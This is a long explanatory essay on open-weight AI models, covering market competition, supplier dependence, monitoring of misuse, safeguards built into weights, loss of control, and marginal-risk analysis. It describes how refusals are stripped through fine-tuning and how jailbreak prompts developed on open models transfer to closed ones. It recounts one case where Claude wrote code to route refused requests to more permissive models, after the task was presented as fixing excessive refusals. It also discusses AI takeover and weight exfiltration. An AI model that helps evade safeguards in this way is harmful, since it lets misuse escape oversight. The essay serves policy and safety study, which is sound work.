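People who have downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely, but they can't make the developer publish the next one. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer, and conclude that developers publish mainly for longer-term reasons. If those reasons weaken, developers may stop, leaving customers with a model that gradually falls behind unless another developer releases a better one.

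### Price competition

The developer of a closed model sets its price. If a model's weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can offer it, usually without paying the developer. These hosts sell the same product, so a host that charges much more than the cost of chips and electricity will lose customers to a cheaper one. Closed models don't face this direct competition, but their customers can switch to an open-weight model if it is good enough.

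In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) compared the prices of open and closed models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models cost about six times as much per token on average, but they still handled about 80% of the tokens and accounted for over 95% of the revenue. On public tests, the best open-weight models usually caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months.

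Open-weight models may matter more than their revenue share of below 5% suggests, because price competition would keep their revenue low. Suppose customers use 20 million tokens from open-weight models at $1 per million and 80 million from closed models at $6 per million. They spend $20 on the open-weight models and $480 on the closed ones, so the open-weight share of revenue is 4%, whereas at equal prices it would have been 20%.

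People often attribute a similar pair of figures, 20% of usage and 4% of revenue, to Mozilla's first report on open-source AI (July 2026), as *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) does. In its own summary of the report, Mozilla gives the same revenue share but puts usage at roughly a third. The 20% matches Nagle and Yue's 2025 result, and use of open-weight models has grown a lot since then.

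Data from another gateway, run by the software company Vercel, show how quickly usage shifted. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) covers the months to July, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports the August figures.

| Period | Where | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
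|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | About 20% | Under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| June 2026 | Vercel's gateway | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | Vercel's gateway | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | Vercel's gateway | 56% | 14% | Kitson |

On OpenRouter the change was greater still. Tunguz, an investor, puts the open-weight share of tokens there at 69.1% in a 2026 snapshot.

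None of these figures covers the whole market. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of it in 2025, and the gateway figures exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that gateways also attract customers who like to switch between models. The open-weight share of all AI use is therefore probably lower than these figures. But the figures also miss some open-weight use, because nobody can count the people who run models on their own machines, and Vercel's open-weight figures cover only four Chinese developers.

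It is harder to explain why so many customers pay for closed models. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where a customer had used a closed model although a cheaper open-weight one scored better. Switching to the open-weight models in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving would be about $24.8 billion in 2025. They suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or a lack of information may keep customers on closed models. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

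The estimate relies on test scores, which may make open-weight models look better than they are, as the wider gap on Artificial Analysis' revised index suggests. A customer who paid more for a closed model in 2025 may have known from experience that it worked better.

Another study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), concludes that customers respond little to price. A model that was 10% cheaper had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones were often better, so it can't show what would happen if a developer cut a model's price or if a cheaper model of the same quality appeared. In Vercel's data, however, three in four teams that used the gateway heavily in both June and July 2026 changed the model for at least a tenth of their work.

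### Leaving a supplier and running a model privately

A customer on Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code, but switching elsewhere can take much more work. Nagle told Eastwood that companies refine their systems around a particular closed model and then build more on top of it, so moving to an open-weight model costs money at first even if it saves money later. Companies may have to rewrite their instructions, repeat their tests and find out where the new model fails.

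A company that hosts a model privately doesn't need an outside supplier to run it, but has to do that work itself. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, at 27%, followed by security and compliance, maintenance, and the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Larger companies were hardly more likely than smaller ones to put open models into use, which suggests that money alone does not solve the problem.

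A customer could also leave one closed supplier for another, but open weights give customers a model that no supplier can withdraw. Many businesses learned in June 2026 why that might matter.

On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter restricting access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Restricting access by nationality was difficult, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

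The government cited national security but did not publish the order. Export laws normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the department extended them to the use of a model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

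A customer can use a closed model only while the developer is willing to provide it and the government allows the developer to do so. An American business that had done nothing wrong lost Fable 5 because of a rule about foreigners. If the business had been running an open-weight model on its own servers, the model would have kept working.

But the order covered only two models, so customers could use Anthropic's other models or switch to OpenAI or Google. A contract with a second closed supplier would have protected them from this order, while an open-weight model would have covered a wider one. The open-weight model would have been a weaker substitute, since even Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced a month later, trailed Fable 5. Customers would also have needed to run it on their own hardware to be fully protected, because a government can order a hosting company to stop offering it. In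 July, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

Vercel's data provide little evidence of how customers respond when they lose a model they rely on. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, its daily volume went back almost exactly to its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month were new to it. This does not show that earlier customers left for good. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before the order, so few teams had had time to try it, let alone depend on it.

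### Distribution to users

Most people use AI through an app such as ChatGPT, or through an assistant that a company has built into their phone or office software, and never choose a set of weights. Open weights let a new company build such a product without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they do not bring it any users. A company that already has hundreds of millions of users can download the same weights. A free model does little to change this advantage, which is what Whittaker means by entrenched reach.

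Mozilla also thinks competition has moved to the software around the model, which determines what information an AI system can access and retain, and what actions it can take. It says changing this software can affect performance more than changing the model. A business might switch from Claude to Kimi K3 and still depend on the company whose software stores its files, instructions and past work.

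Even people who run models on their own computers usually rely on Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues found that it is involved in almost every step, since people find models there, convert them with its scripts, and load them through features its engineers added to llama.cpp. In February 2026, Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face as employees. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 of Hugging Face's more than two million models account for nearly half of all downloads, so the choices of a few developers spread widely.

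Hugging Face's position gives it less power than a closed developer has over its model. The llama.cpp code is still under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, and people can host model files elsewhere. If Hugging Face began to charge for downloads or favour one chip manufacturer, others could set up an alternative, but they would need people to maintain it. Independent contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in its first months, but only about 30% by 2026. Lee and colleagues also found that the companies that release models do little of the work needed to make those models run in llama.cpp.

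### How much partial competition constrains the largest companies

Supporters of open weights can accept nearly all of this and still reply that competition in one part of the market is worth having. Widder, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, partly agrees. Lee and colleagues, including Widder, write that the competitive gains from open models are real but depend on Nvidia's software and on Hugging Face.

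The reply relies on the fact that competition can affect a company's decisions before the company loses most of its customers. Suppose a closed developer sells tokens at $10 per million and running the model costs $5 per million. If it raises the price to $11, its profit per million rises from $5 to $6. The increase lowers total profit if it drives away more than a sixth of sales, because five-sixths of the old sales at $6 bring the same profit as all of them at $5. An open-weight model that this share of customers would accept could therefore hold down the price for everyone. The same reasoning applies to other terms, such as restrictive rules on use or a plan to retire a popular model. If customers get what they want by threatening to leave, the open-weight model's market share will not show its effect.

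Some evidence suggests that open weights reduce the largest AI companies' power in the market for cheaper models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models' prices with their scores and found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models led at the top. It also suggests that competition caused much of the fall in price for a given level of performance. By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months. But better chips and more efficient models also lower prices, and closed developers compete with one another. No one has measured what closed models would cost if open-weight ones did not exist.

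Open weights should also limit what a model's own developer can charge. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices, the first increase that Mozilla had recorded for an open model. Other hosting companies could keep offering the models whose weights DeepSeek had already published, and could set their own prices.

Competition at the expensive end looks much weaker. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July 2026 because customers moved to cheaper models, and would hardly have changed if they had kept June's mix. Many moved to cheaper closed models from the same company, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times the average of its competitors' in June and 4.4 times in July, but the company still received 65% of all spending. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days Astra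 accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models.

The largest companies can therefore charge a high price for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. How long they can do so depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and they accounted for all the growth in open-weight spending in July. In the same month, the four largest closed developers' combined share of spending fell to 89%, after seven months at 93% or more. Google accounted for most of the loss. If open-weight models stay about three months behind, a closed developer has to keep improving its models to keep its high prices.

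Whittaker also objects that a handful of people make decisions for everyone else without public scrutiny. Lower prices would not resolve this objection, because a business that pays less for tokens has no more say over what companies build or whose data they use. Lee and colleagues propose lasting public funding for the software that runs open models, and rules to keep models compatible with different tools. These measures would make it easier to leave Hugging Face or Nvidia, but they would not fund training a new model, which still takes more computing power than most universities and many governments have.

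## What a developer can no longer do after releasing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch off the copies other people make. Businesses lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because its developer could switch it off for everyone, but the same power lets a developer cut off a criminal's access. Most arguments for caution about open weights start from the loss of this power.

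### Controls before and after release

A closed model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can check every request and answer with a classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous content. The developer can also keep logs, notice when a series of harmless-looking requests is dangerous in combination, and close the account that sent them. If the model has a fault, the developer can replace or withdraw it for all users at once.

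After release, the developer keeps these powers only over the copies it runs itself.

| Control | Closed model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | The developer can screen all of them | Hosting companies can screen their customers' requests, but people running private copies can leave the filters out |
| Watching for abuse | The developer can log and compare sessions | Hosts can watch their own customers, but no outsider sees private use |
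| Banning accounts | The developer can ban a user, who may return under another name | Hosts can ban customers, but a private copy needs no account |
| Correcting faults | One update reaches everyone | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies still work |

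A criminal who rents Kimi K3 from a careful host may face much the same checks as a Claude user, but can look for a less careful host. A group with its own servers doesn't need a host. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

Users can also remove the refusals that a developer has trained into a model. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, put the number of models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards at about 7,000. Some people just want a model that doesn't refuse innocent requests, but a would-be criminal can also download a model that someone else has already altered.

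Because released weights are permanent, researchers can repeat a test on the same model, but a dangerous fault also stays in every copy that its owner does not replace.

### What monitoring catches and what it misses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these controls in use. It describes people the company caught using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 for hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report can't show what share of misuse the company catches. Anthropic also sells monitored access, so it benefits if people believe monitoring works, though it reports many failures.

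Monitoring worked best where Anthropic had built a classifier for a particular danger. In May 2026 its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute look for changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They banned the accounts, helped take down the relays that hid the users' location, and shared their findings with other AI companies and government authorities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, since similar research can lead to vaccines.

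The platform's operator was back within days and then changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the new code because the operator described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, and the researcher used two of its weakest. The company judges that these two models helped mainly with clerical tasks.

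Anthropic had more trouble with people who hid their identity or purpose. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The traffic blended in with the customers' own, and the hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A group in northern Yemen divided its programming for guided rockets among many sessions so no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which appears to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

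Banning an account does not stop software that already runs elsewhere. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the ban did not stop the system itself because it uses AI models running on local computers.

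If all these people had used open-weight models on their own hardware, no classifier would have triggered an investigation, and Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban. Even with a closed model, though, Anthropic had only partial control. Some of the people it banned lost time and had to rebuild their access, and the company gained information it could pass to others, but it did not keep all of them from using AI, or even Claude.

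Developers of closed models also struggle to keep others from copying their models' abilities. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to help train its Qwen models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the company. According to Anthropic, Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. If that is right, open-weight models can gain some of a closed model's abilities without its safeguards, even when the closed model's weights never leave the developer's servers.

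### Whether being watched deters attackers

Monitoring could also deter misuse, which would then never appear in such a report. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of exposure helped limit attackers' use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Attackers could open fake accounts and coax a closed model into helping them, but the developer logged what they did. If anyone later discovered the operation, the logs would reveal the attackers' methods, goals and targets.

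Soon after the release of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Saxe considered it the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to do such long tasks. An attacker could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, with no logs for anyone else to read. Saxe expected criminals without the hardware to rent access from other criminals, as they already do with stolen passwords and hacking tools.

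The evidence that record-keeping deters attackers is mixed. Anthropic's hacking cases run to August 2026, after GLM-5.2 came out, so some attackers kept using Claude even though their use was recorded. They may have found Claude better, or thought stolen keys, which also left someone else to pay the bill, hid them well enough. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who use Claude, so it can't tell how many had moved to private models or had never dared to use a closed one.

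The evidence is clearer for another crime, making images of child sexual abuse. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove such images from the internet. The foundation observed that offenders prefer openly released models because the models run offline, where there is little chance of anyone moderating or detecting what they do.

Saxe does not conclude that governments should try to stop the release of weights. Saxe expects attackers to get capable agents anyway and wants defenders to have the best models first, including the restricted Mythos. The programmer antirez similarly complains that open-source maintainers outside restricted programmes miss security bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers can train open-weight models to hack. An open-weight model may be the strongest tool these maintainers can get.

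### Why it matters that release is permanent

Some invented figures show why a developer might hesitate to do something it can't undo. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone discovers a harmful use of a model, and that this use costs society $10 billion a year. If the model is closed and its developer withdraws it within a month, the expected loss (the chance of the harm multiplied by its size) is:

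0.02 × $10 billion × 1/12 ≈ $17 million

If the developer has released the weights, the harm continues until people find a defence or stop using the model. If that takes two years, the expected loss is:

0.02 × $10 billion × 2 = $400 million

The discovery is equally likely in both cases, and the harm is equally bad while it lasts, so the whole $383 million difference comes from how long the harm lasts. A closed developer can wait to see whether a problem appears and then act, whereas a developer that publishes the weights has to decide beforehand.

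The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring misses the harmful use for six months, the closed model's expected loss rises to $100 million. If defenders find a remedy for the released model within six months, its expected loss falls to $100 million. The result also depends on which other models are available, because withdrawing a model achieves little if the people misusing it can switch to an equally good one.

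Release also has benefits to weigh against the extra loss. If lower prices, private use and outside research made publishing the weights worth $1 billion more to society than keeping the model closed, release would be the better choice at a 2% chance of harm, and at any chance up to about 5%. People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about release because they estimate the chance of harm or the benefits differently, and no one can measure either very well before the model is out.

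One benefit of open weights is that nobody can withdraw a downloaded model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

In an expected-loss calculation, a 2% chance of losing $20 billion is also no worse than a certain loss of $400 million. That may be reasonable for fraud or stolen data, where a society can absorb the damage. It is much less reasonable for a pandemic, because no later saving would make up for the deaths. Catastrophic-risk advocates mostly have irreversible harms like this in mind, which partly explains why a small probability matters more to them than to people who think mainly about ordinary crime.

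### The case for caution about misuse

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and thorough case for caution. They worried that future models might help non-experts obtain biological weapons or give hackers the means to disrupt essential services. If such a model did serious harm after release, its developer would have no "undo" function.

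Supporters of release often compare models to open-source software, where openness tends to help defenders because people can find and fix flaws and users can install the fixes. Seger and colleagues thought this would work less well for highly capable models, whose flaws take more time and money to study and often have no straightforward fix. Products built on the old version may keep the flaw, and anyone who wants to exploit it has good reason not to update.

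Release can also weaken the protections on other companies' models, including closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to develop prompts that overrode safeguards. The researchers found that the same prompts also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They concluded only that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release "at least initially", and that these might become safe to release later as defences improved. Developers could meanwhile release models in stages and give researchers and auditors special access. They also warned that a model can be dangerous without being among the best, because if a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a weapon, a model that reaches it a year after the leading one can help too.

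Alexander agrees that misuse is the more troubling danger from open weights, but does not want safety advocates to campaign for a ban now. Alexander argues that governments rarely act to prevent a disaster but react strongly after even a small one. Criminals may use open-weight models to hack companies and do billions of dollars of damage, and Alexander expects the government to step in then, long before the internet collapses. In Alexander's view, people should use their limited political influence to push for preventive action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

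This argument is harder to apply to biological attacks. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. Alexander argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a small AI-assisted attack would be enough to alarm the government. But Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small one might not happen in time to serve as a warning.

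A ban after the first attack could stop developers from releasing stronger models and hosts from offering existing ones, but it could not retrieve the copies people already had. Waiting for an attack before imposing a ban is fairly safe if each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because the model that causes the first small disaster is then nearly the most dangerous one in circulation. If a single release brings a large jump in ability, the dangerous model will be out before the warning comes.

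So far there has been some time to react. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats an earlier judgement that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, although Lambert considers the model about as good at hacking as the first version of Mythos. Lambert had expected open weights to speed up a growing problem, not cause a sudden collapse. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. The lack of visible change in the first weeks is weak evidence of the model's eventual effects, because people can keep using it for years.

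### Loss of human control

Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim, whereas in a loss of control the AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could take power from people altogether.

A closed developer can watch its own model for signs of such behaviour, limit what it can do, and shut it down. Anyone running an open-weight model can do the same with their own copy, but no one can do it with every copy. A closed model would also have to copy its weights off the developer's computers before it could run outside the developer's control. Seger and colleagues listed this among the more speculative dangers. A released model's weights are already outside those computers, although a large model would still need someone to provide expensive chips.

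Alexander nevertheless thinks open weights add little to the danger of a takeover, because the best closed models are about six months ahead. If the leading companies learned to make their models reliably follow human intentions while open-weight models remained dangerous, people would have about six months to learn what each new level of ability made possible, and to use the closed models to prepare, before open-weight models caught up to that level. The defenders would still have the stronger AI after that.

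This argument depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models, whereas the argument about misuse depends only on what the model can do. A six-month lag doesn't make a model any less useful to someone planning an attack, though it gives others time to prepare. The lag matters more if the danger is a contest between AI systems, where the strongest has the advantage.

Open-weight models may lag by less than six months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On general tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in early December. A company might fix a known fault in its own software in three months, but hospitals, power companies and governments often need much longer to change theirs.

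Alexander's argument also depends on the closed models being trustworthy, which Alexander says nobody currently knows how to ensure. If they are not, the six-month lead gives no protection. But then the first dangerous system would probably be a closed one, which restricting open weights would not prevent.

Building on this point, the LessWrong user danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the main danger is AI systems helping to build better and better AI systems until no one can contain the result. This would most likely begin inside a leading company, with a model the public has never seen. Current open-weight models are not intelligent enough for it and can't work on their own for long enough, and smaller developers lack the computing power for the research and training. danielms therefore wants governments to halt development at the leading companies,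 and sees no need for them to ban open weights. The author discloses at the start that they work for a company that serves open-weight models.

The argument about computing power is strong for individuals and small groups, who can't train a successor to the model they download. It is weaker for Alibaba, Amazon and Meta, which publish weights and have their own very large data centres. It could also weaken for later open-weight models, which might be able to do much more of the research than today's.

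Restricting the leading companies would also leave the risk from open-weight models, which those companies' own safety work can't remove. Even if every closed developer could control its models perfectly, its methods would protect only the copies it ran. People using open-weight models could leave those methods out to save money or because they didn't believe in the danger.

But open weights also help people study how to keep AI under control. Casper, who warns about nearly all the losses described here, says it is hard to overstate how much good open models do by spreading power and enabling safety research. For example, outside researchers might use open models to develop ways of detecting deception. If these methods also work on closed models, releasing weights could reduce the danger that danielms considers most urgent.

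### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer that wants to publish a model and still limit its misuse has to build the protection into the weights. The usual method is to train the finished model further so that it refuses dangerous requests or seems to forget dangerous knowledge ("unlearning"). According to Casper, even the best of these protections usually survive only a few dozen steps (small adjustments to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

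*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, says that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The alternative is to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the training data for terms common in writing about dangerous biology, and about 92% of the documents passed this check. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the others. In a milder version, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored some of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

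The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these than a model trained on all the data, but equally well on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing material, for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training.

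Later studies tried to improve on this, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and fragments from the training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning after this filtering as after unlearning, compared with only 1.5 times as much after removing whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also periodically trained the model to do worse on the unwanted subject. Bringing the medical knowledge of a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone.

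These are real improvements, but the models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. The token-filtering study also found that larger models need proportionally less fine-tuning to recover what the filter removed. The 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment are about 0.05% of the text used to train the models. Filtering makes an attacker do more work, but still far less than training a new model would take.

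A filtered model can also use dangerous information placed in its prompt, for example by a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their models. A safeguard added after training helped, but none of the defences they tested held when an attacker combined fine-tuning with supplied information. antirez is more optimistic, arguing that a model with little training in a subject can't make up for it with the limited text that fits in a prompt. Both could be right, since answering a test question from a supplied document is much easier than carrying out a long laboratory project.

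Developers have to find dangerous material before they can filter it out of training data, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling of huge datasets as the main difficulty. It favours training methods that concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of the model, which the developer can delete before release. It cites an experiment in which one such method still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled.

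Some harmful abilities may be much harder to separate from useful ones than knowledge of particular viruses is. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but finding a weakness in a program draws on the same skills as writing or repairing one. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking might therefore leave the model bad at programming. Strict filters in biology also remove knowledge that can help people develop vaccines.

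Casper describes an alternative called split deployment, in which a developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. The developer could then still refuse requests or withdraw the model. But users would again depend on the developer, and Casper says researchers have yet to make the method secure, efficient and competitive.

A developer that relies on filtering training data has to get it right before release, because it can't change the copies others have downloaded. Casper wants testers to attack a model's weights before publication, as a hostile user would, because testing the unaltered model shows only how it behaves with its safeguards intact. If the developer also published the filtered training data, outsiders could search it for anything the filter had missed.

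## How the marginal-risk argument works

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm that the release adds to what would have happened without it. If criminals can already do the same damage with a search engine or another company's model, the release may add little, so losing control of a model does not by itself make the world more dangerous. "Marginal" here means additional, and the addition can be large.

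Supporters of open weights often use the idea of marginal risk to argue that people exaggerate the dangers of release. The best-known version is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give six steps for assessing a possible misuse.

### The six steps

The researchers adapted the steps from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse, using evidence available in early 2024.

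| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already make such images |
| 3. Existing defences | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
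| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | People have fine-tuned open models to depict particular victims |
| 5. Difficulty of defending | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can act against versions made for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders must keep access to the best tools and use them | Better safeguards on future models will not affect the old ones |

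Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws but considerably worsened the problem of fake sexual images, which had real victims and few good defences.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from when models were much weaker. In the researchers' demonstration, Llama 2 and ChatGPT both spotted a well-known type of memory error in a short piece of code. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

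They also scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse linked to open models. Only one study fully covered all six steps. Four of the others gave no adequate evidence that open models added to the risk.

| Misuse | Evidence of added risk | An example of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Absent | How well email services and operating systems already block them |
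| Cyberattacks | Absent | A comparison with closed models or information on the internet |
| Disinformation | Absent | Whether cheaper text would influence anyone, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | Absent | A comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | A thorough comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Fake sexual images of adults | Partial | A comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
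| Images of child sexual abuse | Complete | Nothing major |

The cyberattack study was the 2023 paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues that made the early case for caution. Kapoor and colleagues found that it did not specify who the attackers would be or how common malware attacks already were.

The study of child abuse images was much more thorough. As a starting point, it found that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also showed that most of the computer-generated images came from Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, and examined the weaknesses of several possible defences.

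Kapoor and colleagues point out that the gaps do not mean the other six studies were wrong. A study that never compares a model with a search engine can't show whether the model is more dangerous. Seven studies are also a small sample, and the researchers did not require them to have compared open models with anything. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in open models.

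### Calculating the added harm

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two expected harms (probability times size, added up over everything that might happen):

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both amounts should allow for what defenders will do. Suppose a company is about to publish a model that can help criminals break into small businesses, and that each successful attack costs $1 million. With the new model, criminals would make 1,200 attempts a year, and at first 15% would succeed, for an expected harm of $180 million. But security firms would use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. If this reduced the success rate to 10%, the expected harm would fall to $120 million.

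Without the release, criminals would use older open-weight models. They would make 1,100 attempts a year and succeed in 10% of them, causing $110 million in losses. The marginal risk is therefore $10 million a year. Leaving out the defenders' response to the new model would raise the estimate to $70 million.

The marginal risk can also be negative. If the security firms reduced the success rate to 9%, the expected harm with the release would be $108 million, which is $2 million less than without it.

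These figures are invented, and in practice people can rarely estimate any of them well. But the calculation shows that testing what a model can do gives only part of the answer. An analyst also needs to know how many people would try to misuse the model, what they would use otherwise, and how quickly defenders would react.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline is the situation without the release. In the table below, the new model still leads to $120 million of expected harm a year, and only the baseline changes.

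| What criminals have without the release | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected harm | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, but no language models | 800 | 5% | $40 million | $80 million |
| Web search and closed models | 1,000 | 9% | $90 million | $30 million |
| All of these and earlier open-weight models | 1,100 | 10% | $110 million | $10 million |

An opponent of the release could say that it adds $80 million of harm and a supporter could say $10 million, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly because they would be answering different questions. A developer deciding whether to publish this model should use the last row, because the older models will remain available either way. The first row is more useful to a government that wants to know how much more dangerous AI as a whole has made the world.

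The US government chose a demanding version of the test. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, which President Biden had ordered. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights, the risk from other technology and less powerful AI, and the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. In the example, roughly the last $10 million would meet all three conditions.

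Most commenters on NTIA's plans supported looking at marginal risk, including Meta and Microsoft but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing epidemics. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

In August 2025, OpenAI used two baselines when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in several years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They then compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They gave such comparisons more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene once the model was published.

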